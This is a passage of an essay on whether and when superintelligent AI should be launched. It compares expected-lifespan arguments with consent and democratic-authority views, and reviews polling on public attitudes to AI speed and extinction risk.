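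She might reasonably prefer to wait until more is known. That preference could be an informed one, since being informed includes knowing how little anyone knows. Railton's adviser might want the actual person to seek more knowledge, and so could well approve of waiting.

Waiting is easier to justify if she can stop when she learns that progress is slow. Suppose she doesn't know whether the five-year delay would cut the risk from 10% to 5% or only to 9%. If she has to commit to all five years in advance, she should do so only if she is at least 82% confident of the larger cut, because she would gain about 10 expected years if she is right and lose 44 if she is wrong. Now suppose the risk falls evenly over the five years, and after one year she will know which rate is correct. If progress is slow, she can stop waiting and still have about 1,251 expected years. With that option, she needs to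 be only about 48% confident of the larger cut to start waiting.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. When AI first becomes capable enough to be launched as superintelligence, nobody in the model knows how dangerous it is. The risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers then work on making the system safer and test it each time they have lowered the risk by another fifth. A system with a 20% risk has a 20% chance of failing a test. Leaving aside the improvements from safety work, a single pass lowers the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%.

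The best policy in this model is to launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and to keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than to set a fixed date. The expected delay is usually short but greater than zero, and the launch typically comes within a year or two unless the system starts out very dangerous. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether the people in charge are willing and able to let the results affect their decision. Someone who doubts that companies racing each other would do so might prefer a fixed delay, even though it is cruder.

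In this model, the waiting happens after the system has been built and can be tested. The model therefore supports a wish to pause before launch more clearly than a wish to slow AI research now. A poll question about whether AI is moving too fast does not distinguish between these two wishes.

Like Bostrom, poll respondents who would accept superhuman AI only after proof that it is safe make the launch depend on evidence, but they ask for far more of it. The tests in his model can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Respondents would have to lower their standard if they cared only about living as long as possible and accepted his estimate of how much superintelligence would add to their lifespans. They could keep a higher standard if they had little use for the extra centuries or cared a great deal about humanity's survival, and neither attitude would have to change however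 much they learned about AI.

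## The view that wishes count as consent

Suppose a woman with severe heart disease refuses a bypass operation. Her surgeon has explained that the odds are good, and her family thinks she is making a terrible mistake. The surgeon still must not operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a substantial intervention on a competent adult without her consent is wrong even when it would help her or other people, and even when she agreed several times before changing her mind. The main exception is severe danger to others.

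People who treat wishes as consent think the public is in her position. If most living people do not want superintelligence soon, launching it would wrong them even if Bostrom's arithmetic is correct. The prospect of 1,400 more years of life might be an excellent reason for people to agree, but someone would still have to get their agreement.

On this view, a refusal can count even when it rests on a mistake, whereas Harsanyi and Railton discount uninformed wishes. If a man refuses a safe, urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him, medical practice still forbids doctors from forcing it on him. He has to understand the operation to give valid consent, but a valid refusal requires much less understanding. Some philosophers disagree and would let doctors treat him, because they think his choice is not rational or not really voluntary.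 But if current practice is right, an advocate of faster AI can't set aside the public's refusal just by showing that people overestimate the danger.

One reason to give a layperson a veto over experts is to respect her authority over her own life. Another is to protect her, because some doctors are overconfident and some researchers put their careers before their patients. Even someone who counts only interests should care about that protection. AI companies stand to make a great deal of money from developing AI quickly, and they test their own systems for danger. Requiring them to persuade everyone else first might protect people even if consent had no value in itself.

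### Who decides in the surgery analogy

Kulveit complained that Bostrom drew an analogy with surgery but left out the patient's preferences, as if a utilitarian planner were to decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can help inform it. Similarly, he said, one can work out how different launch dates would affect people without saying who should choose the date.

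This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. A patient who refuses surgery has no complaint against a statistician who publishes survival rates. But Bostrom added that processes that are neither morally optimal nor maximally legitimate will probably determine the outcome, and that the main question is therefore how various people might nudge it. If the patient has the final say, only some nudges are acceptable. Trying to convince the public that an early launch is worth the risk is like advising the patient, but helping a company launch against the public's will is more like holding her down for surgery.

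Häggström thinks Bostrom's silence about consent in the paper itself suggests a shockingly elitist attitude. That charge seems too strong, because Bostrom accepts in his reply to Kulveit that the patient decides, but he doesn't say who the patient is when everyone is being operated on.

### A risk imposed on everyone at once

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift. The driver asks the family in his car whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. They refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. An advocate of speed could answer that the story leaves out the reason for hurrying.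 If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, the jump might be worth a 1% risk, and the passengers might well disagree about it.

Giving everyone a veto can work in a taxi but not in a society. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. If any chance of harm does, nobody may drive through a town without permission from everyone who lives there. Sven Ove Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk. A cut-off at, say, one in a million would avoid this but looks arbitrary. People who believe in rights don't usually think a theft must reach a certain value to wrong the owner, and Nozick points out that even stealing a pin does.

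Hansson suggests that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations often override it. It is hard to say when they do. He thinks part of the answer is exchange, as when two neighbours each accept the danger from the other's driving. More generally, exposing a person to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

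Superintelligence may not pass this test, even though the people who launch it would share the danger and everyone might share the medicine. Bostrom assumes in his calculations that everyone would get the medicine, but this is uncertain. The terms would also be worse for the young, who can more easily wait for a safer launch. And while most people who put up with traffic can also drive, very few will ever be able to expose Altman to the same kind of risk by launching a superintelligence themselves.

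### Agreement that nobody has to give

Contractualists, who judge actions by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, try to keep the idea of agreement without requiring everyone to actually agree. Johann Frick developed a version for risky choices called ex ante contractualism, which assesses people's claims by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. As *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines the theory, people should follow principles that permit whatever satisfies the strongest individual claim. On this theory, many weaker claims do not add up to a stronger one.

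Applied to the timing of AI, this would let one dying patient's claim defeat the claims of any number of 20-year-olds. Suppose the catastrophe risk is 10% now and will be 5% in five years, and that a successful launch gives each person 1,400 years. Waiting raises a healthy 20-year-old's expected years from 1,260 to about 1,330, a gain of 70. An 80-year-old with a 5% yearly chance of dying loses about 226 years by waiting. A patient who will otherwise die this month loses practically all of the 1,260, and so has the strongest claim. More generally, if the risk now is p, a young person could gain at most about p · 1,400 years from waiting, while the dying patient loses (1 − p) · 1,400. The patient's claim is therefore stronger whenever the risk is below 50%.

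Many people would take this as a reason to reject the theory rather than to launch. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues more broadly that the theory's implications are very hard for contractualists to accept, and recommends an ex post approach, based on how people actually end up faring. That approach would not obviously help a cautious majority either, because some people are certain to die of disease during any delay, whereas a launch might kill nobody.

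Harsanyi's version of hypothetical agreement amounts to counting interests again. He imagined people choosing a society's rules before they knew their place in it, each with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. They would choose the rules that offered the best expected life, which is close to what Bostrom calculates for the average person. Neither Harsanyi's argument nor Frick's requires a poll, because neither depends on actual people's permission. For living people's wishes to count as consent, the consent has to be actual. Unanimity is impossible, so some collective procedure has to take its place.

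### What a majority can authorise

Häggström accepts that giving every individual a veto would have stopped most of the technological progress that made people rich. He also reports Hansson's view that anything less should not be called informed consent, because people cannot opt out. He therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. In August 2025 he thought the world had neither such campaigns nor such voters. In his later reply to Bostrom, he suggests consent from a solid majority of the world's population, which means more than four billion people.

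Strictly speaking, a majority vote isn't consent. If 51 of the 100 patients on a ward vote for surgery, the surgeon may not operate on the other 49. But a majority may have authority, meaning a right to settle a question that people can only settle together. Everyone has to live with the same launch date, so some people won't get their way whichever date is chosen, but a vote at least gives everyone an equal say.

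Plato argued against democracy by saying that people who need governing should go to those who are able to govern, just as a sick man goes to a physician. One well-known answer is Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority of a large group is very likely to be right if each member judges independently and is more often right than wrong. It is hard to be confident that most voters would be more often right than wrong about when to launch superintelligence, so the case for letting them decide is stronger if it rests on fairness.

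Voters would also have to know what they were authorising. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" to mean the highest risk of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue, and he puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns that a company might apply such a limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried a 2% risk, humanity would be slightly more likely to be extinct than alive at the end, and people who had agreed to a single 2% risk would not have agreed to that.

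### The demand for public buy-in

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed about 134,000.

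The signatories were an unusual mix. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. Others included the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

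Under the second condition, the prohibition would stay in place until the public wanted a superintelligence, even if scientists agreed that they could control one. Russell described the statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which covers only the first condition. The statement doesn't specify how strong the public support must be, whose support counts or how to measure it.

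Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and that the institute had asked and been told no. The institute's survey covered only Americans. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. His figure counts everyone except the 5% who favoured fast, unregulated development, so it includes people who would welcome superintelligence if it were regulated.

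### Whether delay harms the sick

Barnett starts from a presumption of liberty, the opposite default. He thinks people should be free to innovate, because innovation has lifted billions out of poverty and lengthened their lives, and because making a whole society more cautious usually takes coercion. He sees no reason to think the Industrial Revolution would have turned out better if Britain had controlled it tightly.

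A presumption of liberty is easiest to defend when people endanger only themselves or others who have agreed to the risk. If Barnett is right that the danger is small, building AI may be, like driving, a risk that people have to tolerate from one another. But they would not have to tolerate a 10% risk, and few defenders of liberty would let a factory owner take that chance with the neighbours' lives.

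Barnett also argues that delay does harm. Someone who stopped a surgeon at gunpoint from saving your life would have harmed you, and he thinks a government harms the sick in the same way when it forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper replied that failing to help people is different from harming them. A cancer patient can sue the factory whose pollution made her ill, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure, or the agency that turned down the grant.

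Barnett answered that the difference is coercion, since the scientist only declines to contribute while the government blocks others who want to. The commenter disagreed, arguing that a surgeon who abandons a patient halfway through an operation harms the patient without coercing anyone, and that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist but not the people later discoveries might have helped. Barnett thought it irrelevant who could sue whom, because the patient dies either way.

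The implications of the consent view depend heavily on whether delay harms people or only a launch does. If only a launch does, it needs their permission and must wait until they give it. If delay harms the sick, it needs their permission too. Some people would refuse a launch and others would refuse a delay, so a strict rule against harming anyone without consent would then forbid both and give no guidance.

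Barnett's example is convincing partly because the operation endangers nobody except the patient. If it also had a 10% chance of blowing up the hospital, most people would let a bystander stop the surgeon, even if they agreed that this harmed the patient. Medical ethics has a similar exception for when a patient's choice puts others in severe danger. So even if Barnett is right that delay harms the sick, it doesn't follow that a government would be wrong to impose it. How dangerous AI is, and how much safer a delay would make it, matter more than the definition of harm.

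### The people a majority would bind

A man with three months to live might gladly accept a 20% risk of catastrophe for a chance of a cure. If the treatment endangered only him, a defender of consent would have good reason to let him try it. But he can't accept the risk on his neighbours' behalf, and wanting the cure does not by itself give him a right to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that a transplant patient who autonomously refuses to wait in line still has no right to the next organ.

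But a vote gives the dying man the same weight as a student who would lose almost nothing by waiting a year. Bostrom notes that many public policy formulas give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and he thinks doing so here would favour an earlier launch. A majority that makes the dying man wait might at least try to help him in other ways. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the statement, wants rapid development of AI tools that help cure diseases, without autonomous machines smarter than humans. Barnett doubts this would be enough, because he expects that better medical AI alone would not reverse ageing or cure cancer. He also thinks general-purpose systems are dangerous for the same reason they are useful.

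The wishes of a majority in one country also fall short as consent because most of the people affected live elsewhere. *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, which deals with economic projects in developing countries, defends a Participation Principle, under which the people affected by a risky decision should take part in making it. By that standard, Americans could neither consent to a launch on behalf of Indians or Nigerians, who would die with them if it failed, nor refuse the medicine for them. An American law that stopped American companies would not be presented as the world's decision, but it might still delay a cure for people who had no vote on it.

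A worldwide ban would need much broader authority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades. Its drafters acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. The parties to such a treaty would be governments, some of them unelected, so even universal ratification would not prove that most people had consented to the delay.

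### Whether a poll can express a refusal

A patient refuses surgery by telling the surgeon, who then has to stop. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast is giving a stranger an opinion, usually with no idea that the answer might bind anyone. Consent also applies to a particular act under a particular description, and a person who says AI is moving too fast hasn't specified an act. The Future of Life Institute's question about whether anyone should develop superhuman AI comes closer to specifying one, but the respondents were not deciding anything.

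However, defenders of the consent view may not need to show that people have refused. A surgeon needs a competent patient's "yes" and can't operate just because the patient has said nothing. If launching superintelligence also requires permission, defenders need only point out that nobody has given it. Polls help their case mainly by making it hard to claim that people have tacitly agreed. The many Americans who use chatbots have not, by doing so, agreed to the launch of a very different product.

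A more serious argument for tacit agreement is based on the role of elected governments. Voters authorise legislators to decide which risks companies may impose, and a legislature that could stop AI development but lets it continue has arguably given permission. Democracies handle most new technologies this way, and nobody expects a referendum on each. Häggström would answer that voters have not had a real chance to choose a policy on superintelligence. This answer gets weaker as AI becomes a larger issue in elections, and it would fail if a well-informed electorate repeatedly chose candidates who promised faster AI development.

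A referendum would let people refuse in a way that a poll doesn't, because voters would know their answers had consequences and would have heard both campaigns. But it usually offers them a proposal that someone else has written. Hansson objects to applying informed consent to whole groups partly because it focuses on whether people accept a finished plan and neglects their part in developing the alternatives. A legislature, or an assembly of ordinary citizens with time to hear experts, can amend a plan. Either could, for example, permit research on superintelligence while requiring a separate decision before launch, or combine a delay with more money for medicine.

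The procedure would also have to let people change their minds. A patient can withdraw her consent at any time before an operation, and a legislature can repeal a ban that turns out to cause too many deaths. Nobody could undo a launch that went wrong, so approval given years earlier, before the system was built, would be a poor substitute for asking people again just before the launch.

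## Whether the answers are firm, and whether information changes them

McNeil, Pauker and Sox found that people choose surgery more often when its results are described as odds of living rather than odds of dying. If poll answers about AI depend on wording in the same way, they can hardly count as refusals of faster AI, and they are a poor guide to what people would want after learning more.

### Opinions formed on the spot

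In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews in which researchers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave electricity and housing to private business, many people changed sides between interviews and then changed back, with no sign that anything had persuaded them. Converse concluded that most of them had no real opinion and were picking answers more or less at random. He called these answers non-attitudes. In a later experiment, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a fictitious law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975.

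John Zaller gave a kinder account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He thought most people hold many loose and conflicting considerations, and answer a pollster by averaging over whichever ones come to mind. A woman may believe both that AI will help find cures and that it will put her nephew out of work. If she has just seen a report about layoffs, she says AI is moving too fast. A month later she might say the pace is about right, without having changed her mind about anything. On this account her answer reflects things she does believe, but it should be steady only if most of what she has heard points the same way. New information should also move people most when they have heard little before, provided it reaches them.

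Many people have heard little about superintelligence. *my hobby running deranged surveys*, an informal series of online polls of Americans, found in mid-2025 that only 25% thought superhuman AI would ever be possible. About half a year later, 35% did. People are also unsure who is ahead in the race with China, which politicians often give as a reason for speed. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were level, and 33% were not sure.

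### How far wording moves the answers

Some changes of wording barely affect the answers. In April 2023 YouGov asked three groups of respondents about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% when the question gave no background, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders who had called for a pause, and 60% when it also included a short opposing statement. Rethink Priorities (2023) then tried a wording it considered more neutral and found 51% in favour, 25% against and 20% neutral. Among people who took a side, support was 67%, compared with 74% for the YouGov version that presented both sides. An older survey experiment, reported in GovAI's *Appendix C*, asked whether society should manage the technology carefully, and the answers did not depend on whether the question used the term "AI", "robots" or both.

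Larger gaps appear when pollsters describe AI differently or offer different answer choices. The 58% in the table comes from a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,000 Americans, described in *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026).

| Subject | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| A federal agency that regulates AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines | 55% in favour (Monmouth University, January 2023) | 70% in favour (Rethink Priorities, April 2023) |
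| Whether AI will do more good than harm | 9% say more good (Monmouth University) | 48% say more good (Rethink Priorities) |
| Stopping AI | 58% would push a button to stop it advancing (Teslo) | 21% prefer a ban on more powerful AI to safety rules (AI Policy Institute) |
| A life of plenty in which people work only on what they like | 51% in favour if robots do the rest | 38% in favour if magic supplies the goods |

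The first three rows compare different polls, so differences in samples and dates may explain part of the gaps. Still, 9% and 48% are far apart for polls taken within months of each other. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth University's description of AI, as computers that can think for themselves, made people imagine something hostile. The poll in the third row offered no alternative to the button, whereas the AI Policy Institute offered safety rules.

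The last row comes from the informal polls. Their author had expected at least 80% to like the idea, and reworded the question to remove any hint of robots taking jobs, but support fell. A third version asked whether it would be good if everyone earned ten times as much, and 39% said yes. Even free abundance did not get clear majority support in these polls, though advocates of speed might expect people to change their minds once they hear how good the future could be.

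The preference for caution is fairly firm, because more people supported a pause than opposed it however the question was worded. Support for a complete halt is much less firm.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) partly corrects for this. Respondents rate the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" from 1 to 7, then rate its opposite, which is scored in reverse. The final score averages these two ratings with a third, for another statement in favour of slowing down. Someone who strongly agrees with everything scores (7 + 7 + 1)/3 = 5 instead of 7, which is still mild support because the midpoint is 4. The same survey measures support for bans with three statements that all favour one, so the same person would score 7. Most polls have no such check, including the AI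 Policy Institute's, whose finding that 82% want companies to hold back until they can control superhuman AI comes from a single statement of this kind.

A sponsor can also influence results by choosing what to ask and which answers to publicise. The AI Policy Institute describes its work in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) as educating the public about the urgent need for oversight of superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns to prohibit it. Pew and AP-NORC, which have no such aim, also get large majorities on the general pace of AI. Fewer independent polls cover superintelligence, but they don't suggest that campaigners invented the opposition. In the informal polls, 75% called building superintelligent AI a bad idea and 6% a good one. In the Blue Rose Research poll, 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all, compared with 30% in the Future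 of Life Institute's survey who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

Reminders about China increase support for developing AI quickly. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people about AI development policies, had them consider the threat of China taking the lead, and asked again. This time, 33% wanted development as quickly as possible, apparently 14 points more than before. Because the same people answered both times, some may have guessed what the pollster was looking for. Even after the reminder, two-thirds did not choose speed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that when voters had to choose in an April 2026 poll, most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

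Experiments that vary the mention of medical benefits would be more useful here, but they are harder to find. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) describe a related experiment in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. A reminder about cures might well do the same, though people may care more about cancer than about emissions, and wanting less regulation is not the same as wanting faster development.

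### The trade-off missing from the polls

No representative poll seems to have asked people to weigh years of delayed cures against a stated reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The closest thing is a web page, *Should we build ASI*, where visitors are asked to imagine a global vote on artificial superintelligence. If the majority votes yes, there is a 90% chance of a utopia in which medicine has cured all diseases and people can live as long as they want, and a 10% chance that everyone dies. This question covers both the benefit and the danger, but the page's voters are not a representative sample of any population. They also have no option to wait, so the page tests only Bostrom's crude choice between building superintelligence now and never building it.

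A pollster could easily write a better question. Respondents could be told that a launch today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, that waiting five years would lower the risk, and that about 310 million people would die of ordinary causes in the meantime, many of whom the new medicine might have saved. Each randomly assigned group would see a different figure for the lower risk, say 9%, 7%, 5% or 2%.

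The woman in the earlier example, who wants as many years as possible, should accept the wait only if it lowers the risk below about 5.7%. If most people accepted the delay when it lowered the risk only to 9%, they must care about something besides their own survival, or doubt that they would get the medicine. If they accepted it only when the risk fell to 5% or less, their wishes would closely match Barnett's test, and the dispute would be about how much a delay would reduce the risk. Current polls are consistent with either result.

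The polls do suggest that people don't connect superintelligence with the longer lives it might bring. In the informal polls, 66% of Americans said they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, with the freedom to change their minds. If that figure and the 75% who oppose building superintelligence are both right, then at least 41% of Americans want such a life but oppose the technology that Bostrom expects to provide it. Some of them may think the benefit doesn't justify building superintelligence, and others may never have heard that anyone links the two.

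### How much people care

A preference theorist who counts wishes by their strength needs to know whether people care about AI or only give an opinion when asked. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Nearly all of the 27% (25% of the whole sample) did not name it.

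People rank issues partly by what they think politicians can do about them this year, so someone who fears extinction from AI may still rank it below petrol prices because she thinks of it as distant or out of anyone's hands. The low ranking could also mean that she doesn't really expect AI to kill her children. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion. Polls did little to predict how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans, because until then the loss was hypothetical. The same poll found that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where people have already seen it happen.

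Other surveys also rank AI low. Blue Rose Research (2026) placed it 29th out of 39 issues in January 2026, though it had risen more in importance over the past year than any other issue. In a survey of about 2,000 adults in each of Britain, France, Germany, Poland and the United States, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). But people also fear that AI will worsen unemployment and mental health, so a low rank for "AI" understates how much they care about its effects.

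The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested whether opinions about AI would affect votes. In March, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) had predicted that AI would be a key issue. Days before the vote, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters in a new study opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Afterwards, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although pro-safety campaign groups had done well and industry groups had done badly. Candidates had talked mostly about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

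Voters who wanted slower AI also had no obvious party to vote for. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that few Americans thought either party would handle AI better, and in the informal polls two-thirds did not associate preventing an AI catastrophe with either party. The election result is therefore weak evidence that people don't care, and somewhat better evidence that most did not care enough to make AI outweigh everything else.

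### How likely people think extinction is

If people want slower AI to protect their own survival, the strength of their case depends on how large they think the danger is. In a second poll, in June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26% and the median was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% said there was no chance.

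To see how all of these can be true, suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 83. The most common answer is 1. The median is 15, halfway between the two middle answers, 10 and 20. The answers add up to 260, so the mean is 26, and the last three people account for nearly three-quarters of the total. High answers can raise the mean a lot because an answer can be up to 85 points above the median but only 15 points below it. Some of the high answers may not be estimates at all, since psychologists have found that people often say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea.

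The delay that the break-even rule allows depends heavily on which of these figures is used. Suppose a person has a 1% yearly chance of death and cares only about being alive after the launch. Even if waiting removed the danger completely, she should accept at most about one year of delay if she puts the risk at 1%, the most common answer. The limit is about 16 years at the median of 15%, and about 30 years at the mean of 26%. A campaigner who quotes the mean can therefore make the public seem willing to wait a generation for safety, though the most common answer justifies waiting only about a year. The median is the natural figure for a majority decision, because half the public is on each side of it.

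Small changes in the question also produce very different numbers. When Rethink Priorities offered answers in words in April 2023, 9% thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. YouGov asked that month without a time limit, and 44% called extinction very or somewhat likely. The survey in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) used a slider that started at zero, which may well pull answers down.

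Newer polls mostly ask whether people are concerned rather than asking for a percentage. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The Future of Life Institute cites 37% from a YouGov poll in March 2025. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Concern probably grew between the last two polls, given the news about AI in 2026, but a "potential threat" is milder than the end of the human race, so the jump from 37% to 73% exaggerates the change. Rethink Priorities points out that someone who says she is concerned might mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that it keeps her awake.

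People can also give answers that seem to contradict each other. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, yet Android Central ran the headline *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). People who hold both opinions might be agreeing with each statement as it is put to them, or they might expect humans to destroy humanity with AI's help. The second explanation is consistent with Quinnipiac University's finding that Americans worry much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself.

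### What information does

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard University, and the audience answered the same questions before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results for the 89 people who completed both surveys. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. One counterargument was that language models may understand human values well because they learn from human writing.

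The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something about as bad, rose from 50% to 70%. This jump overstates the change, because respondents chose from seven broad ranges and the median only had to cross from one range to the next. The mean rose by about six points, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
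|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Zaller's account predicts this pattern, because people who already knew the arguments had less to learn from hearing them again. All four groups had given similar estimates before the event, so the newcomers ended up more worried than the self-described experts. The talk may have informed the newcomers, or it may have persuaded them before they had heard the best replies. A talk by Barnett might have made the same people less worried. The downward shift among experts comes from only two people. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and people who go to a talk with that title on a weekday evening are not typical.

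People who did not choose to hear about extinction seem to respond to it less. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. An hour with Soares differs greatly from a short campaign message, so the two findings are compatible. But they suggest that ordinary news coverage will change how people feel about their work and families more than it changes their estimate of catastrophe risk, which is the number used in the break-even rule.

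Many people don't believe hopeful messages about AI. In a survey described in Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find*, the claim that AI will create productivity that benefits everyone had a net trust rating of −20, and the claim that it will not cause widespread job losses had one of −41. The public may also distrust an advocate who says superintelligence will cure their diseases, whether or not that distrust is justified.

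So far, people's opinions have moved in the direction of the information they were given. Soares's audience became more worried about risk, and readers of good news about AI and the environment became less keen on regulation. Neither result shows what people would think after hearing both cases at length.

A deliberative poll about when to launch superintelligence would be the nearest practical thing to asking for people's true preferences in Harsanyi's sense. In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a random sample, give them balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree, and then survey them again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one with Meta in 2023, involving about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, but the subject was how chatbots should behave. In Belgium, 60 citizens chosen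 by lot met over three weekends in 2024 to draw up recommendations on AI for European leaders. A British panel of about a dozen people did something similar around the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Citizens' panels are good at producing proposals, and a dozen people can question an expert more closely than any survey allows, but the panels are too small to measure how far a whole population's opinion would move.

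*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), the largest recent international study, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. All respondents read the same balanced information about the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, and then chose between pairs of proposed regulations. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This method, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature affects people's choices without asking about it directly.

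People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other features. This preference is weaker than in some American polls, where 80% chose caution, but it is harder to dismiss because the wording did not favor safety and everyone had just read about the benefits. It was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. The premise that most people alive want slower AI is therefore less secure for the world than for the United States. But the study found no sign that people in India or China would put innovation first.

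Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more strongly, as did older, richer and better-educated people. So an advocate of speed can't easily attribute the demand for rules to ignorance. But people with high incomes, higher education and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than other people did. These findings don't show that learning about AI changes people's minds, since people who worry about AI may be more likely to read about it.

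### Researchers and insiders

AI researchers have more information about AI than the public, so comparing the two groups gives another clue about how information affects people's views. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers with British public surveys from 2023. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. And 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives at all, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

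But the two groups picked the same three harms as the most likely: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They also seem to want similar rules. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a Pew survey that compared the public with 1,013 AI experts and found the experts much more hopeful, but both groups in favour of more regulation. They also cite a survey of 475 members of a professional association for AI researchers, in which 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing human-level AI directly. A similar share of Americans tell pollsters they would rather have AI developed carefully than quickly.

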